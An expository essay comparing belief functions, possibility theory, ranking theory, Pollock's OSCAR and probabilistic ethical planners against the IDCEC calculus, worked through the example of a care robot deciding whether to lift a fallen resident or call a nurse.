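A probability of 0.5 can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is none. The theory of belief functions, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed, distinguishes these cases. The robot divides a total weight of 1 between F, ¬F and "either", which holds the uncommitted weight. If the robot assigns 0.6 to F and 0.1 to ¬F based on the camera image, 0.3 remains uncommitted. The robot's *belief* in F is 0.6, the weight that supports it. The *plausibility* of F is 0.9, all the weight that does not count against it.

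Dempster's rule combines independent sources by multiplying their weights, discarding the products that conflict and scaling up the rest. Suppose the resident's alarm pendant gives 0.5 to F and leaves 0.5 uncommitted:

1. The camera's weight on ¬F conflicts with the pendant's weight on F. That product is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, which leaves 0.95.
2. The combined weight on F is (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) / 0.95, or about 0.79.
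3. The weight on ¬F is 0.1 × 0.5 / 0.95, or about 0.05, and about 0.16 stays uncommitted.

Belief in a fall has risen from 0.6 to 0.79 because two sources agree, an effect that IDCEC's printed rules cannot produce. But the rule can give badly wrong results when sources conflict. Suppose the camera gives 0.99 to a fall and 0.01 to a seizure, while the pendant gives 0.99 to exercise and 0.01 to a seizure. A seizure is the only possibility that both sources give any weight, so after scaling the robot is certain of a seizure, even though each source gave it only 0.01.

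Núñez, Scheutz and colleagues (2013), in *Modeling Uncertainty in First-Order Logic*, extend belief functions to first-order formulas. Each formula has an interval [α, β], where α is its belief and β its plausibility. They found that Dempster's rule would give "φ and ψ" the same weights as "φ or ψ", so they use a different rule for combining premises. Under it, each bound follows the weakest-link rule, so the interval for "φ and ψ" has the smaller of the two lower bounds and the smaller of the two upper bounds. For example, if F has [0.6, 0.9] and S has [0.4, 0.8], "F and S" has [0.4, 0.8].

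It has the odd consequence that "she has fallen and she has not fallen" gets the interval [0.1, 0.4], because that is the interval for ¬F. In ordinary belief-function theory, a contradiction always has belief 0. Núñez and colleagues define such graded contradictions on purpose, but it is unclear what a robot should do with one.

Their version of "φ, and if φ then ψ, therefore ψ" is more worrying. In their example, φ is certain and the conditional has [0.5, 1], so ψ gets [0.5, 1], which is sensible. But suppose F, "she has fallen", keeps its interval of [0.6, 0.9], and "if she has fallen, she needs help" has [0.7, 1]. Solving their equations then gives "she needs help" an interval of [0.7, 1], a higher degree of belief than the premise that she has fallen. If we read the lower bounds as probabilities, the probability that she needs help is guaranteed to be only at least 0.6 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.3.

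A designer can still use intervals to weigh stakes. If the probability of S lies between 0.4 and 0.8, the expected harm of lifting her lies between 20 and 60, and calling a nurse is better across the whole range. If the nurse is an hour away and calling has a harm of 40, neither action is better across the whole range. The designer then needs another rule, such as choosing the action with the smallest worst-case harm, which is still calling the nurse.

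### What the weakest-link rule means in possibility theory

Possibility theory gives every situation a degree of possibility, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (nothing counts against it), and at least one situation must have 1. The robot might start with these degrees:

| Situation | Possibility |
|---|---|
| She has fallen, and lifting is safe | 1 |
| She has fallen, and lifting is unsafe | 0.4 |
| She has not fallen, and lifting is safe | 0.3 |
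| She has not fallen, and lifting is unsafe | 0.2 |

A statement is as possible as the most possible situation in which it is true. Its *necessity*, N, is 1 minus the possibility of its negation. So N(F) = 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and N(S) = 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. "F and S" is false in the last three situations, the most possible of which has 0.4, so its necessity is 0.6. In general:

N(φ ∧ ψ) = the smaller of N(φ) and N(ψ)

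The weakest-link rule is right for necessity because necessity measures how far-fetched even the easiest way for a statement to be false would be. A tenth premise lowers a conclusion's necessity only if it is easier to doubt than each of the other nine. The rule gives wrong answers only when people read the grades as measuring how often conclusions are true, which is an easy way to read IDCEC's levels because they have names like "more likely than not".

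Necessity also resembles IDCEC's levels in that a statement and its negation cannot both have positive necessity, but both can have 0, which corresponds to "counterbalanced". Possibility theory also needs little input from the designer. Culka (2018), in *A Probabilistic Modelling Approach for Rational Belief in Meta-Epistemic Contexts*, cites the observation that possibility measures rest on an ordering rather than on addition. For the weakest-link rule, only the order of the four situations matters. The drawback is that the theory cannot express the odds in a fair lottery, where it is fully possible for each ticket to win, so the necessity that any given ticket will lose is 0.

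Possibilistic logic, which attaches a minimum necessity to each formula, can also limit the effect of contradictions. Dubois and Prade, in *Possibilistic Logic, Preferential Models, Non-Monotonicity and Related Issues*, describe it as a logic that allows partial inconsistency. Suppose the camera supports F at 0.7 and the silence of the pendant supports ¬F at 0.3. The degree of inconsistency is 0.3, the strength of the weaker formula. The robot accepts only conclusions stronger than that, so it still believes that she has fallen.

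This blocks the ward robot's proof that there was a fire. Its cameras gave conflicting reports of equal strength, and everything the robot derived from that conflict had the same strength as the contradiction, so it would discard all of those conclusions. But it would also have to discard unrelated beliefs of that strength or less, such as a belief that the kettle is on.

The designer can rate outcomes on the same scale from 0 to 1, so that the robot can choose between actions. A common cautious rule gives an action a score in each situation, which is the larger of the outcome's value and 1 minus the situation's possibility. The action's overall score is the lowest of these. If a serious harm has value 0, no harm has value 1 and calling a nurse has value 0.9, then lifting her scores 0.6, because the situation in which it injures her has possibility 0.4. Leaving her scores 0 and calling scores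 0.9, so the robot calls. If the nurse were far away and calling had value 0.5, the robot would lift her. The rule works only if a grade of 0.6 for belief is comparable with a grade of 0.6 for value, and it is unclear how a designer would establish that.

### Ranking theory and a change of mind

Ranking theory, by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, gives each situation a whole-number rank for how surprising it would be. At least one situation has rank 0, meaning it would be no surprise at all. A statement has the rank of the least surprising situation in which it is true. The rank of a statement's negation measures how firmly an agent believes the statement.

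| Situation | Rank at first | Rank after she cries out |
|---|---|---|
| She has fallen, and lifting is safe | 0 | 2 |
| She has fallen, and lifting is unsafe | 1 | 0 |
| She has not fallen, and lifting is safe | 2 | 4 |
| She has not fallen, and lifting is unsafe | 3 | 2 |

At first, the robot believes with firmness 2 that she has fallen and with firmness 1 that lifting her is safe. It believes both together with firmness 1, by the weakest-link rule. Then it touches her arm and she cries out, which the designer has rated as evidence of strength 3 against lifting. The revision has two steps:

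1. The robot adds 3 to the rank of each situation in which lifting is safe. The ranks, from top to bottom, are now 3, 1, 5 and 3.
2. It subtracts the lowest rank, 1, from all of them, so that one situation again has rank 0.

The robot now believes with firmness 2 that lifting her is *unsafe*, and its belief that she has fallen keeps its firmness. A second, independent cry would raise the firmness of the new belief to 5. If the robot instead learned that the first cry had come from the television, it could subtract the 3 that the cry had added and recover its original beliefs. IDCEC's schemata, as printed, allow neither the strengthening nor the retraction.

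Ranks can also represent stakes if each rank stands for a tenfold drop in probability. The designer writes each harm as a power of ten and takes the exponent, so 100 becomes 2 and 10 becomes 1, then subtracts the rank of the harmful situation. Before the cry, lifting scores 2 − 1 = 1, calling scores 1 and leaving her scores 2. Lifting and calling correctly tie, since a 10 per cent chance of a harm of 100 is an expected harm of 10. After the cry, lifting scores 2, so the robot calls the nurse.

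Finding the ranks is the hard part. A sensor reading does not show that a cry counts 3 against lifting, just as it does not show that a fall is "likely". A designer could estimate the ranks from records of how often residents cry out when lifting is safe and when it is not, but the same records would also give the probabilities.

### OSCAR's argument strengths

Pollock's OSCAR starts from individual reasons. *Defeasible Reasoning* treats perception as fallible, so a wall's looking grey is a reason to believe that it is grey, but not a conclusive one. The camera image is likewise a reason to believe that the resident has fallen. The designer gives each reason and premise a strength, such as 0.7 for the image and 0.6 for the premise that lifting her is safe.

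In *Degrees of justification*, Pollock endorses the weakest-link rule, so the combined conclusion has strength 0.6. He also denies that two arguments for a conclusion can justify it better than the stronger one alone. If the pendant supplies a second argument for a fall, at 0.5, the robot's belief in a fall stays at 0.7. This seems wrong for independent sensors, but it keeps the robot from counting a single fault twice. A designer who knows that the sensors are independent can give the robot one stronger argument by adding the premise that residents have nearly always fallen when both sensors signal a fall. Justifying that premise, though, requires records of how often the two signals are right together.

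Pollock accepts, however, that counterarguments can add up to a limited extent. An exercise mat under the resident is a reason of strength 0.4 to think that she has not fallen. If, for illustration, each counterargument subtracts its strength from that of the belief it opposes, the mat would lower the belief in a fall from 0.7 to 0.3. In IDCEC the stronger argument prevails at its full level, so someone who later saw only the verdict would not know how strong the opposing argument had been.

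As with IDCEC's levels, the robot cannot sensibly multiply these strengths by harms. It can still weigh stakes if its beliefs contain probabilities. For example, it might believe with strength 0.7 that lifting has a 30 per cent chance of injuring her, and use the 30 per cent to calculate expected harm. Pollock's *OSCAR* describes a fully implemented architecture with a detailed theory of how belief and practical decisions should interact, which is more than the group has published for IDCEC's levels.

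### Beliefs about what the nurse believes

Once the robot has called, the nurse's speed depends on what the nurse thinks is going on. If the nurse believes that the resident is only exercising, the robot should call again and explain. IDCEC can express the robot's view of this directly. With r for the robot and n for the nurse, it is:

B²(r, t, B³(n, t, ¬F))

Standard belief functions, possibility measures and ranks have no operators for another agent's attitudes, so they cannot express, for example, that the robot finds it likely that the nurse finds it overwhelmingly likely that the resident has not fallen. The group's objection to OSCAR's first-order language also applies to them.

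Logicians have extended some of these systems to several agents. Núñez and colleagues mention a logic, based on possibility theory, that represents and merges the partial beliefs of several agents. In a probability logic, each agent can have its own probability function, so the robot might give a probability of 0.6 to the statement that the nurse gives ¬F a probability of at least 0.9. Other logics can therefore express nested graded belief too. The main advantage of the cognitive calculi is that they cover belief, perception, communication, intention and duty in one language.

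Naumov and Tao (2019), in *Knowing-How under Uncertainty*, nest attitudes whose grades have a physical meaning, the precision of a sensor. In their example, a car is about to run a stop sign at 55 mph in front of a self-driving truck. The truck can avoid a collision by accelerating if the car is doing at most 58 mph, or by braking if it is doing at least 56. The truck's radar is accurate to within 6 mph, so the car could be doing anything from 49 to 61, and neither action is safe at every speed in that range. With a radar accurate to within 2 mph, the truck would know to accelerate.

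A second autonomous car, driving behind the first, measures its speed to within 2 mph and knows how imprecise the truck's radar is, so it can know that the truck does *not* know how to avoid the collision. An engineer can look up these grades in a radar's specification, but cannot look up whether a belief is "evident". However, the range does not show which speeds within it are more probable, so it cannot be used to calculate expected harm. Naumov and Tao grade knowledge, not belief, and in their logic whatever an agent knows is true.

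### Ethical planners that use probabilities

Researchers in machine ethics have also built probabilities into planners. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner that can apply several moral theories at once. It uses the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's suggestion that we judge a decision by imagining looking back on it from each of its possible outcomes.

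For every possible outcome of every plan, the program constructs an argument that the plan was right. An argument for a different plan attacks it if, according to some moral theory, the other plan turned out better and also had better prospects at the time of the decision. The *non-acceptability* of a plan is roughly the probability that it leads to an outcome whose argument is attacked. The program chooses the plan with the lowest non-acceptability.

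This gives a sensible result for the care robot. If the robot lifts the resident and injures her, the argument for lifting is open to attack, because calling would have turned out better and had a lower expected harm (10 against 30). If the robot calls when lifting would have gone well, calling turns out worse, but it still had the lower expected harm, so the robot can defend its decision. Lifting has a non-acceptability of 0.3 and calling has 0.

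Kolker and colleagues test the planner on a dilemma about a diabetic, Hal, who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour, Carla. In the simple version, a delivery will arrive in two hours. If Hal waits, he has a 60 per cent chance of dying in each hour, so his probability of surviving is 0.16. If he steals, the probability is 0.6 that both survive, 0.15 that only Hal dies, 0.15 that only Carla dies, and 0.1 that both die. Each death has a utility of −10, so the expected utility is −5 for stealing and −8.4 for waiting.

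A utilitarian theory therefore favours stealing, but an absolute rule against theft condemns it. If the two theories rank equally, waiting has a non-acceptability of 0.84 and stealing has 1.0, so the program chooses waiting, and Hal would probably die. (The printed formula counts every attack separately, which would raise the figure for stealing to 3 but leave the order unchanged.) Many people will find waiting a poor answer. The program chooses it because the rule against stealing counts fully against every outcome of theft, including the most likely one, in which nobody dies.

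Kolker and colleagues ran a larger version. Hal waits up to 200 minutes in ten-minute steps, risks arrest on the way to Carla's house, and can leave her money for replacement insulin.

| Moral theories | Chosen plan | Non-acceptability | Time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare, ranked equally | steal | 0.109 | 44.5 |
| Carla's welfare first, then Hal's | wait | 0 | 44.7 |
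| Hal's welfare first, then Carla's | steal | 0 | 44.0 |
| Hal's welfare, Carla's welfare and a ban on stealing, ranked equally | steal | 0.237 | 59.2 |
| Hal's welfare and a rule that allows theft with compensation, then Carla's welfare | steal and leave the larger sum | 0.147 | 57.7 |

The plans change with the moral theories in understandable ways. Kolker and colleagues say that non-acceptability falls part of the way back when the rule allows compensation. But the run in the last row also ranks Carla's welfare lower, so compensation may not explain all of the fall from 0.237 to 0.147.

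The times are averages over five runs on a laptop, for a problem with only 286 combinations of state and time. Kolker and colleagues expect time and memory use to grow exponentially, and they recommend the planner for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. They also stipulated every probability, so in this respect the planner depends on its designers as much as IDCEC does. The planner also does not represent what Carla believes or would agree to.

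Upreti, Ciupa and Belle (2025), in *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners*, propose a more general combination of probabilistic and ethical reasoning. An agent has probabilities for contextual factors, cᵢ, such as "she has fallen", and for giving priority to an ethical objective, eⱼ, such as "prevent injury", in each context. It chooses the action, a, with the highest expected utility:

U(a) = Σᵢ Σⱼ P(cᵢ) × P(eⱼ | cᵢ) × u(a | cᵢ, eⱼ)

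If the robot is 80 per cent sure of a fall and gives preventing injury a priority of 0.9 after a fall, that pair has a weight of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 in the score of every action. The 0.8 is the probability that the robot is right about the fall, but the 0.9 is a judgment about how much preventing injury matters. Calling that judgment a probability hides that somebody has to make and defend it.

The proposal also requires the probabilities of all contextual factors to add up to 1, which makes sense only if exactly one factor can be present. But two of its own examples, being in critical condition and having a history of heart disease, can both be true of the same patient. Upreti and colleagues present the framework as a set of components and proposed theorems for later systems, so these faults may be easy to fix.

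### The case against numbers

Probabilities for other people's beliefs are often unavailable. A care home may know how many residents fell last year, but it probably has no record of how often a nurse who heard a particular message believed that the resident was exercising. The designer would have to invent the robot's 0.6 for the nurse's belief, and "likely" would more honestly describe what the designer knows.

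Invented numbers can also mislead. Lifting the resident is the better choice if there is less than a 10 per cent chance that it is unsafe. A designer who guesses 8 per cent makes the robot lift her, and one who guesses 12 per cent makes it call. If the evidence only places the chance between 3 and 30 per cent, the robot's action depends on a guess that nobody could justify. An investigator who later found "0.08" in the robot's log might reasonably assume that somebody had measured it. An interval or a verbal level would avoid this problem, but only the interval shows that the 10 per cent threshold lies within the range the evidence supports.

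The harms are even harder to put into numbers. Kolker and colleagues point out that if an injury has a utility of −10 and a death has −100, then ten injuries are exactly as bad as a death, which few people accept. The care robot's figures likewise imply that ten waits for a nurse are as bad as one serious injury. An earlier version of their method, in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023), lets designers place some outcomes in a higher class, so that no amount of a lesser good can outweigh them. It accepts both verbal and numerical estimates of probability.

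The same paper describes a difficulty, raised by Hansson, with using rules instead of sums. A rule that forbids every action with any chance of causing a violation would forbid almost everything, so the designer needs a probability threshold. If that threshold depends on the action's benefits, the rule starts to turn into a form of utilitarianism. The same difficulty applies to the thresholds that turn IDCEC's beliefs into duties.

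### When levels and probabilities rank options alike

The Rensselaer group has compared its calculi with OSCAR and ASPIC+ by checking them against its list of required features, and Kolker and colleagues do not discuss IDCEC in their review of related planners. Neither the comparison nor the review involved running IDCEC and a probabilistic planner on the same problem. One can still work out when likelihood levels and probabilities must agree.

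The simplest case is a choice between plans that have the same goal and do the same harm if they fail. Expected harm then depends only on the chance of success. If a more probable success never gets a lower likelihood level, a robot that picks the plan with the highest level of success will choose the same plan as one that picks the highest probability, except possibly when plans with different probabilities tie for the highest level.

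Plans with several premises are harder, because the weakest-link rule ignores how many premises there are. It still ranks plans correctly if the levels are far enough apart. Suppose that a premise at a given level always has the same chance of being false, and that each step up the scale divides that chance by ten. Let the weakest premise of plan A be one level higher than the weakest premise of plan B:

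1. If B's weakest premise is false with probability e, then B fails with a probability of at least e.
2. Each of A's premises is false with a probability of at most e/10. If there are k of them, A fails with a probability of at most k × e/10.
3. A is therefore the safer plan whenever it has fewer than ten premises.

The rule works for longer plans when the gaps are larger. Dubois and Prade relate possibility theory to the philosopher Ernest Adams's semantics, which takes this idea to the limit by letting the probabilities of conditional statements come arbitrarily close to 1.

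For IDCEC's scale to have such gaps, its upper levels would need probabilities close to 1. If a belief that is "more likely than not" is wrong 30 per cent of the time, a "likely" one could be wrong only 3 per cent of the time, an "overwhelmingly likely" one 0.3 per cent, and an "evident" one 0.03 per cent. Every percept is "evident", so the robot's camera could make no more than three mistakes in 10,000 readings, which would be hard to achieve in a dim bedroom.

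When the actions do different amounts of harm, agreement also depends on where the designer puts the boundaries between levels, as it did in the Monty Hall game with four doors. If "unlikely" covers everything from 5 to 25 per cent, the robot has to treat a 6 per cent chance that lifting is unsafe the same as a 24 per cent chance, although lifting is better than calling a nurse at 6 per cent and worse at 24 per cent.
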